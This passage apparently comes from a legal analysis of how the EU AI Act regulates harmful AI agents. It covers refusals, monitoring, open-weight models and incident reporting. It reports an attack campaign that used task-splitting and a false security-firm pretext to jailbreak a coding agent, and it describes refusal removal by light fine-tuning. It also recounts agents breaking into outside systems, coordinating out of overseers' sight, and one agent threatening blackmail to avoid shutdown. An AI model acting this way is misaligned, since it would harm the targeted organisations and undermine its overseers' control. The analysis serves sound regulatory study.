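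There is a reasonable argument for this limit. If older models can cause the same harm, restricting the newest ones will not prevent much of it. A law that made model developers responsible for every possible crime would also be difficult to comply with. The argument is weaker where a better model changes the scale of an old crime. People have always been able to write one threatening letter, but an agent that researches 10,000 victims and holds a separate conversation with each does what earlier models could not do reliably. A provider that looked only at the type of crime would miss this change in scale.

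Fraud is the hardest to classify. The Code does not say how many people make up a "large population", but one group that deceives a few hundred pensioners is not targeting one. If a new model allowed hundreds of groups to do the same, the combined effect might qualify, and the provider is supposed to assess the model's risk across all its users.

Commercial models refuse many such requests, but largely because of their providers' policies, reputational concerns and other laws. Article 55 would not necessarily stop a provider from allowing more requests for help with stalking or petty fraud.

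### Case 1: refusals and account monitoring

The person in case 1 probably has no duties under the Act, so the model's provider is the main obstacle to the agent. At every step, the agent sends the destructive goal to the provider's servers. The model can refuse to continue, a filter can block a request, or the provider can notice a pattern in the requests and close the account.

If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to use safeguards like these against systemic risks, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. It does not require the provider to block every agent with a destructive goal. An agent that tweets about the end of humanity does not create much risk, and the Act lets the provider tolerate it. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChaosGPT, probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk,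 so it might not have been subject to Article 55 at all.

#### How often models refuse

In 2024, models could not be relied on to refuse harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 harmful agent tasks, expanded with variations to 440. The tasks covered 11 types of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and required the model to use several tools in the right order. The tools were simulated, so the tasks had no real-world effects. The paper measured how often each model refused and how much of the task it completed when it did not.

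GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, refused about 49% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%, and Mistral Large 2 only about 1%. The researchers then added a standard jailbreak, a piece of text designed to overcome refusals. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell to about 14% and Claude's to about 17%, and the models remained competent enough to carry out many of the tasks. A person like the one in case 1 would have needed no technical skill to copy such a text.

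Later models refused more often, though results varied by test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model had refused all 150 malicious requests in one test of agentic coding. In a separate test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model refused only about 78% of requests for things like malware and spying software without extra safety instructions, and considerably more with them.

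These percentages are hard to compare because each test uses different tasks. They also measure responses to plainly malicious requests, and a capable attacker will usually disguise theirs. A 99% refusal rate may still give little protection against someone who can rephrase a request 200 times, unless the provider notices the earlier attempts.

#### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic described what such an attacker can do in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity by a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

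The attackers had built a framework that divided each operation into small technical tasks, and they told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which slowed the attackers.

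Monitoring eventually worked where refusals had failed. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then improved its automatic detection. These steps are close to the Code's suggestions of analysing logs and collecting information about breaches of a model's terms of use.

The campaign also shows the limits of detection, since some organisations lost data before it was detected. Most of the account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting its response favourably, and some security researchers complained that it published too few technical details for others to check its claims. Still, a company has little reason to claim falsely that spies used its product successfully.

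The person in case 1 is much easier to detect than a state-sponsored group. They have probably typed the destructive goal in plain language, and it reappears in every request, so a provider that monitors accounts at all should be able to find it. It is harder to decide whether an ambiguous agent deserves the same response, because security researchers, novelists and pranksters also write alarming instructions.

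### Harm spread over many steps

A common criticism is that many safeguards examine one request at a time, while the harm an agent does may be visible only across the whole sequence. The espionage group relied on this, because scanning a network, testing a password and sorting a database are all normal tasks for a security engineer.

The same problem arises when nobody has a harmful goal. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad aim, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. A test of single questions would not have revealed this behaviour, because it depended on the agent reasoning from several facts it had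 read.

The Code handles testing well. Its rules on tools and expected use mean that a provider whose customers run agents must test the model as an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues read it this way, with tests that follow a model through sequences of actions towards a goal. The Code also requires providers to test how well their safeguards work, including under attack. A provider that tested refusals only with single requests would struggle to show that its safeguards work for agents.

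But testing can only show that a model is able to cause harm over 300 steps. To prevent that harm, the provider has to connect the steps while a customer's agent is running, and the Code mentions monitoring only as one possible safeguard. A user can also split the work between several accounts or, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did, between several companies' models.

Tests may also miss some risks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular combination of tools and surroundings. They also cite research suggesting that agents can behave well when they expect monitoring and differently when they do not. The Code instructs providers to minimise such deception during tests, but they may not succeed.

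### Case 2: the altered open-weight model

The fraudsters in case 2 run the model on their own computers, so there is no account to close. They have also retrained it to stop refusing. The first legal question is whether the retraining makes them the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the compute spent on the modification as an indicator of such a change.

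| What the modifier knows | Compute above which they become the provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
| Neither, and the original poses systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Neither, and the original does not pose systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

Suppose the group's model has 70 billion parameters and the group trains it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books. The formula gives:

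6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

The threshold of a third of 10^25 is about 80,000 times higher than this, and the group would need nearly 8 trillion tokens to reach it. Even the lowest threshold in the table is about 800 times what the group used. Some methods need almost no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues removed refusals from 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, by directly altering a single pattern in each model's internal calculations (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

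The threshold makes more sense for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training. It also spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But removing refusals can greatly increase the danger with very little compute, so compute is the wrong measure here. The AI Office could argue that the figure is only indicative and that the group has significantly changed the model's systemic risk. The group would then be legally responsible for evaluating the model and reporting on it, but it would not comply.

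#### What the original developer still has to do

The original developer of a model is exempt from most documentation duties if the model does not pose systemic risk and the developer has released it under a genuine open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Neither requirement protects potential victims of a harmful agent, such as pensioners.

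If the model poses systemic risk, its provider loses the open-source exemption and must comply with Article 55 in full. Moonshot's Kimi K3 might well be classed as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. As a Chinese company, Moonshot would then also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

The developer must assess what happens if someone removes the model's safeguards. The Code names fine-tuning attacks, in which further training removes a model's refusals, and requires safeguards to take account of how the developer distributes the model. The guidelines indirectly support this duty. They transfer duties to those who make large-scale modifications partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. Removing refusals with a small amount of training is foreseeable,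 so the original provider should have to plan for it.

A developer that makes its model's parameters public has to do most of this before release. Afterwards, it can search forums and malware for signs of misuse, but it cannot add a filter to copies on other people's computers. The Code refers to withdrawing or recalling a model, but this has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded it. The Code's security measures against theft also end at publication, because anyone can then download the model.

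The developer's most effective options are to offer access only through its own servers at first, or to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Filtering data may help against biological weapons, which require specialised knowledge. It is much less promising against fraud, because an agent that deceives pensioners mainly needs to write friendly, convincing messages, and customers want that ability for lawful purposes. A licence can prohibit uses that seriously threaten public safety and still count as open source, but fraudsters would ignore it.

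A developer outside the EU can also limit its responsibility by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. The guidelines then treat whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU as the model's provider. The fraudsters could therefore acquire a model provider's duties without retraining the model, while the developer that released the parameters would have none of them.

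## Reporting serious incidents to EU authorities

The developer of an open-weight model may first learn of a harmful agent from the police or a newspaper, and the authorities may not learn of it at all. To keep authorities informed, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and of models with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) to report "serious incidents". Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which is better suited to product failures than to agents that achieve harmful objectives.

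### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to at least one of four harms. The European Commission interprets these harms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025. It consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025 and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

| Harm | What the draft guidance includes | An agent that would probably fall short |
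|---|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, serious psychological illness | One that upsets somebody with a week of insults |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Damage that requires rebuilding, or loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore | One that cuts a city's power for an evening and breaks nothing |
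| (c) Infringement of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Significant interference with these rights on a large scale | One that treats a single job applicant unfairly |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that no longer serves its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price | One that slows down a shop's computers for a day |

The word "irreversible" makes it hard for attacks on infrastructure to qualify. If an agent blacked out a city and the electricity company could switch the grid back on, the blackout would count as a serious incident only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped.

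The Commission, not the Act, added the large-scale condition for fundamental rights. Point (c) doesn't contain the word "serious". The Commission reads it narrowly because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. This makes administrative sense, but a court could decide that lawmakers left out "serious" on purpose.

### When the agent works as intended

The Act does not define "incident". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation. Read literally, the draft would therefore exclude harmful agents that work as intended, such as one that defrauds pensioners because its builder told it to.

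This reading is probably too narrow. According to the draft, the EU seeks to align its reporting with the OECD's work. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so harmful use alone can qualify as an incident. The draft's examples of reportable infringements also include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, with no requirement that the exclusion be accidental.

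Whether an agent has malfunctioned also depends on whose intention counts. If the documentation in case 3 describes a neutral screening tool, the agent malfunctions by that standard even when it does what the company secretly told it to do. A commercial model that helps with a fraud has also failed to perform as its developer intended if the developer trained it to refuse. The argument is weakest for the scam agent in case 2, considered as a system in its own right, because its builders wanted the fraud and wrote no documentation describing a different purpose.

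The draft also counts harm only from uses within the system's intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes harm from users' "wrong, unexpected use". It therefore covers a harmful goal that a user types in only if the provider could have foreseen it. Fraud and hacking are easy to foresee, so this should exclude only quite unusual goals.

### Indirect harm and failed attempts

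Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even if another person's decision came in between. One of the draft's examples is a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan.

Many harms from agents would involve someone else's actions in this way. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and publishes an administrator's password, and a stranger uses it to wipe the patient records. The agent has indirectly caused the loss, and the same should hold if the stranger is another agent.

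This test would be far too broad by itself. An agent that books a taxi is a cause of the passenger's death in a crash, because the passenger would not otherwise have been in that car. The separate requirement of an "incident or malfunctioning" excludes such cases, since nothing was wrong with the booking. This is a good reason to interpret "incident" more broadly for harmful agents rather than ignore it.

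Failed attempts fall outside the definition because an incident must *lead to* one of the harms. If an agent tries to open the gates of a dam and a password stops it, there is no serious incident to report. The OECD calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". The safety chapter of the Code of Practice (reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason for a provider to reassess its safety framework or update its risk report on the model, but it does not require a separate incident report.

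The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law that covers important organisations in sectors such as energy and health, also requires them to report incidents *capable of causing* severe disruption to their services. Lawmakers could have used similar words in the AI Act.

A failed attempt can reveal the same harmful objective as a successful one, while there is still time to act on it. But agents often try things that don't work, and if every attempt had to be reported, a company with millions of users could send the AI Office more reports than it can handle. A compromise would be to require reports only of attempts that would have caused one of the four harms but failed through luck or somebody else's defences.

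### Reports on high-risk systems

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, the draft uses the deployer's place of business. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for the worst cases. A provider that is still missing facts can send an incomplete report first.

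The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include changes to log files and system configuration. For an agent, this should cover the text of its instructions, so a company that deletes a discriminatory sentence from them before informing the authorities would breach the rule. An agent that rewrites its own memory can also destroy evidence unprompted, so a careful provider would stop the agent and copy its files before investigating.

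A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification and pass reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights.

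Article 73 requires fewer reports where other EU laws already require equivalent ones. According to the draft, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If an electricity company's AI system let equipment burn, the report would go through NIS2, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Those deadlines are tighter than Article 73's, but the report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which may be less interested in what instructions the AI system was following.

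#### Does Article 73 apply yet?

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article took effect. Article 73 may formally apply already, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter of the Act. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Until 2 December 2027, probably no provider of a stand-alone system has to report under it.

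Some systems may stay exempt from incident reporting for longer, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market appears to cover it. If so, an older recruitment agent could exclude applicants by ethnicity in 2030 without its provider having to report this under Article 73.

### Reports on models with systemic risk

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required providers of models with systemic risk to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report this information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", so the duty could cover both laboratory accidents and incidents that result from a customer's harmful goal.

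Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which leaves its meaning for models unsettled. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission applies the article's four harms to an incident or malfunction of a model and adds "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's parameters.

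The Act gives no number of days for models. The Code of Practice does, and its limits largely match those in Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
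| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the provider knows or suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the response so far. The provider must update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

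The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful output and any safeguards that failed. An agent's inputs include its goal. Few other EU rules would require a company to report to an authority what an agent was told to do. The first report does not have to include this analysis, so the AI Office might not learn the agent's goal for months.

The Commission has published a template for these reports. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal points out that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though providers report in stages. The Commission lists incident reports among the documents that all providers of such models should submit, so the duty also applies to companies that did not sign the Code.

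A provider that monitors its models badly learns of incidents later, so it can report them later without missing a deadline. The Code partly corrects this weakness by requiring providers to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems. Providers must also keep records before anything goes wrong because, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

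### Who would report in cases 1 to 3

In case 1, nobody would have to report an incident. The person who wrote the destructive goal probably has no duties under the Act, the agent is not high-risk, and a few alarming posts cause none of the four harms. If the agent permanently destroyed a hospital's patient records and its model poses systemic risk, the model's provider would have to report the incident. Under the Code, the provider would have two days from learning that its model was involved. It could confirm the model's involvement fairly quickly once it knew which account to examine, since the goal would be in its own logs.

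Article 73 does not cover the fraudsters in case 2 because fraud is not a listed high-risk use. They would have a reporting duty under Article 55 only if they counted as the provider of the altered model. Even then, they would not comply, because they would have to report their own fraud to the AI Office, including the victims and the chain of events.

Otherwise, the duty in case 2 falls on the original developer, if its model poses systemic risk. The developer cannot see what happens on the group's computers, and the victims do not know which model wrote to them. The police might identify the model if they seized the computers, but the developer would still have to hear about it from them or from the news.

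It is also unclear whether lost savings are "serious harm to property". The draft refers to repair costs and purchase prices, which fit damage to physical property, such as a car, better than money taken from a bank account. But under the draft, a loss's effect on people's livelihoods also matters, which is a good argument for including a pensioner's savings. If a victim became seriously ill after the fraud, the illness would count under point (a) either way.

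Case 3 is the clearest because an agent that excludes applicants by ethnic origin matches the draft's example of a reportable infringement. From December 2027, the agent's provider would normally have 15 days to report the infringement. The company using the agent must report its own discrimination in either of two situations. If it commissioned the agent and runs it under its own name, it is the provider and must report to the authorities. If it bought the agent, it must inform both the seller and the authorities.

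Such a company might object that the law cannot force it to accuse itself. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not compel a company to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance may help a company that has had an accident, but an accurate report of a secret instruction to discriminate is hard to read as anything but an admission.

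The reporting duty is more useful when an honest company shares it. If the seller in case 3 regularly tests the system with paired applications, it may discover the exclusion and have to report it, whatever its customer wants. When a dishonest company builds its own agent, there is no honest seller to share the duty.

### What companies reported in 2026

The first serious test of Article 55(1)(c) involved agents that nobody had told to do harm. OpenAI reported their break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident.

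OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it had been unable to confirm the alleged attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

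This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. If its account is right, there was little to report. Even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, an attempt that causes no harm falls outside Article 3(49), and a failed attack is hard to call a "breach" under the guidelines. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, since the only incident it had certainly reported was also its most serious. A narrow interpretation is a problem because the company decides for itself that an event was harmless, and the AI Office can check this only if it learns of the event some other way.

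Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying it had. Both could be right if OpenAI filed after Euractiv's article appeared. The Next Web adds that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

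Without a deadline, a company may be slow to report an incident, as happened in Australia. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

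The Code's staged reports are meant to prevent this kind of delay by requiring a provider to send what it knows within days and record what is missing. But they would not have helped Australia directly, since they go only to the AI Office and authorities in the EU. Neither the Act nor the Code's reporting commitment requires the provider to tell the victim, although data protection law sometimes does.

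Like OpenAI, Google disclosed an incident late. In September, it said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only after a newspaper asked.

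GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, observes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI companies' own announcements. This does not by itself show that mandatory reporting failed, because mandatory reports are confidential. A better sign of failure is that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

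GovAI also criticises the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. The Code requires a root cause analysis, but the company involved writes it. The Hugging Face case supports the criticism, because it took outside investigators, whom OpenAI had let in voluntarily, to challenge the company's first account of the agents' motive. If the AI Office had relied on that account, it would probably have misunderstood what the agents were trying to do.

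### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI reported the break-in, but commentators disagree on whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear. They say Article 3(49) arguably does not cover the attack, because the attack did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

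The simplest argument for a duty to report relies on the Commission's guidelines, which expressly include cyberattacks. Their wording is a little ambiguous, since a breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" could mean only an attack *on* the model. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because its five-day reporting limit applies when the involvement of a provider's model *led to* a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack that ran code on another company's servers fits that description well.

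OpenAI could counter that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms, because neither the guidelines nor the Code can extend the Act. The guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out. The Code is voluntary, and under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of a term defined in Article 3, such as "serious incident".

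The Commission can reasonably answer that the definition in Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models, so the guidelines do not contradict the definition. The purpose of Article 55 also supports the Commission. The article requires providers to manage systemic risks, and the Code lists large-scale cyberattacks as one of them. If the reporting duty did not cover a real attack by hundreds of agents, the AI Office would be badly informed about a risk it has to supervise. But lawmakers used the same words in both places, and a court might hesitate to give them a wider meaning for models without a clear basis in the text.

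A report might have been due even under the four harms. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and EU data protection law exists partly to protect a fundamental right. If the data included personal information about many people, point (c) could apply. But the published accounts describe the data as limited, and the draft guidance would require large-scale interference.

OpenAI could also have argued that the duties in Article 55 did not apply because they start when a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web, the company said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. The same dispute over unreleased models affects the rest of Article 55. The reference to "development" in recital 115 helps the Commission, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

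The break-in was probably reportable, mainly because it closely fits the Code's wording and OpenAI had agreed to follow the Code. The same reasoning would cover the Medicare breach if the Commission considered it serious, since the guidelines do not require the victim to be in the EU.

The duty to report serious incidents would not cover much of what worries people about agents. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' unsanctioned message board and shut it down before any of them attacked Hugging Face, the company would have had clear evidence of agents escaping its control, but it probably would not have had to report a serious incident.

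## Investigation and enforcement by EU authorities

A company may not have to report something like the unsanctioned message board in case 4, but the AI Office can still demand answers about it. Under *Article 88* of the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including most agents. Both the AI Office and the national authorities can investigate, order changes and impose fines, but these powers work best against a company that the authorities can locate.

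### Powers over model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to question model providers (Article 91), test their models (Article 92) and order changes (Article 93).

#### Questions and tests

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In case 4, it could ask for the agents' instructions, logs of their actions and the risk assessment the company made before the test. The AI Office may first hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider. A formal request has more force because the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

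If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its independent Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

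Under these rules, the Commission can request access to a model's parameters, its source code and the servers that host it, as well as every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. For example, they could insert a harmful instruction into an agent's memory halfway through a task and see how the agent responds. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

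The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The safeguard is sensible, but few organisations can evaluate advanced agents, and many of them already work with the companies. METR, which examined OpenAI's agents and which Anthropic has also engaged, has the right experience but might not count as independent.

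#### Orders and urgent measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can also request that the provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

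Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restriction is one of the Act's strongest tools, but a provider can respond that it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, and suggests limits on internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. Such a limit would suit case 4 better than a recall, because the agents did their damage over the internet and customers had no copies of OpenAI's unreleased models to return.

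Because evaluations take time, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and it can keep the model off the market. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Article 101 of the Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" and does not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only settles when it may do so.

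#### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, responds inadequately to a request, refuses access to a model or fails to comply with a required measure. Because negligence is enough, a provider can be fined even if it never intended its agents to attack anyone. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

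For AI systems, Article 99 sets the upper limits and member states write the detailed rules.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A prohibited practice (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties for AI systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% |
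| Infringements by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two amounts normally applies. For a model provider, the percentage is the higher amount once turnover exceeds €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 uses the lower amount. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000 for selling a scam agent, which might be less than it earned from the sales.

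### Powers over AI systems

Market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation also lets them inspect premises without notice, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer those products. For example, an official could pose as a fraudster, buy a scam agent on a criminal forum and study its instructions.

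Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not it is high-risk. Because the definition of risk includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", an authority can consider how people are likely to use a general-purpose agent, even if its provider intended a different use. If an authority has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk, it must evaluate the system and pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market.

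These orders depend on a breach, and an agent that is not high-risk is subject to few rules. For example, a coding agent might be unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, even though its provider has met the transparency rules and the agent manipulates nobody. An authority could conclude that this agent is dangerous and still have no basis in Article 79 for recalling it. Article 82 allows measures against a system that is dangerous despite complying with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk, so it could apply to a recruitment agent but not to this coding agent.

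An authority might instead use the Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies to AI systems and requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that they cannot eliminate in another way. A provider could object that the AI Act's own procedure takes precedence. Recital 166 of the Act refers to general product safety law as a safety net for systems that are not high-risk, but that law mainly protects the consumers who use a product and is less suited to protecting a hospital that someone attacks with an AI system.

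### Who supervises which agent

The July 2026 amendment moved supervision of many agents from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group makes both. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and has new investigatory powers. Other authorities still supervise some systems, including those in regulated products, law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts, and certain other high-risk systems.

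Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on, so the agent should now have a single supervisor. This is a clear improvement because an investigator can examine the agent's tools, instructions and model together. If a start-up builds a similar agent on Claude, however, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, even though the same harmful behaviour might come from either. The national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model provider where this is necessary and proportionate, but it cannot use those powers itself to demand access to the model.

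Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention. Their concern is strongest for agents that combine several companies' products. If an operator switches between models from different developers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, an authority has to find out which model was running at each step before it knows which company the AI Office should question.

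### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining new powers over model providers, the Commission used them for the first time by sending providers a document titled "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed this first use in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU.

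The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These may prove as useful as the requests. An engineer who sees agents behaving strangely in a test can tell the AI Office even if the employer has decided the event is not a serious incident.

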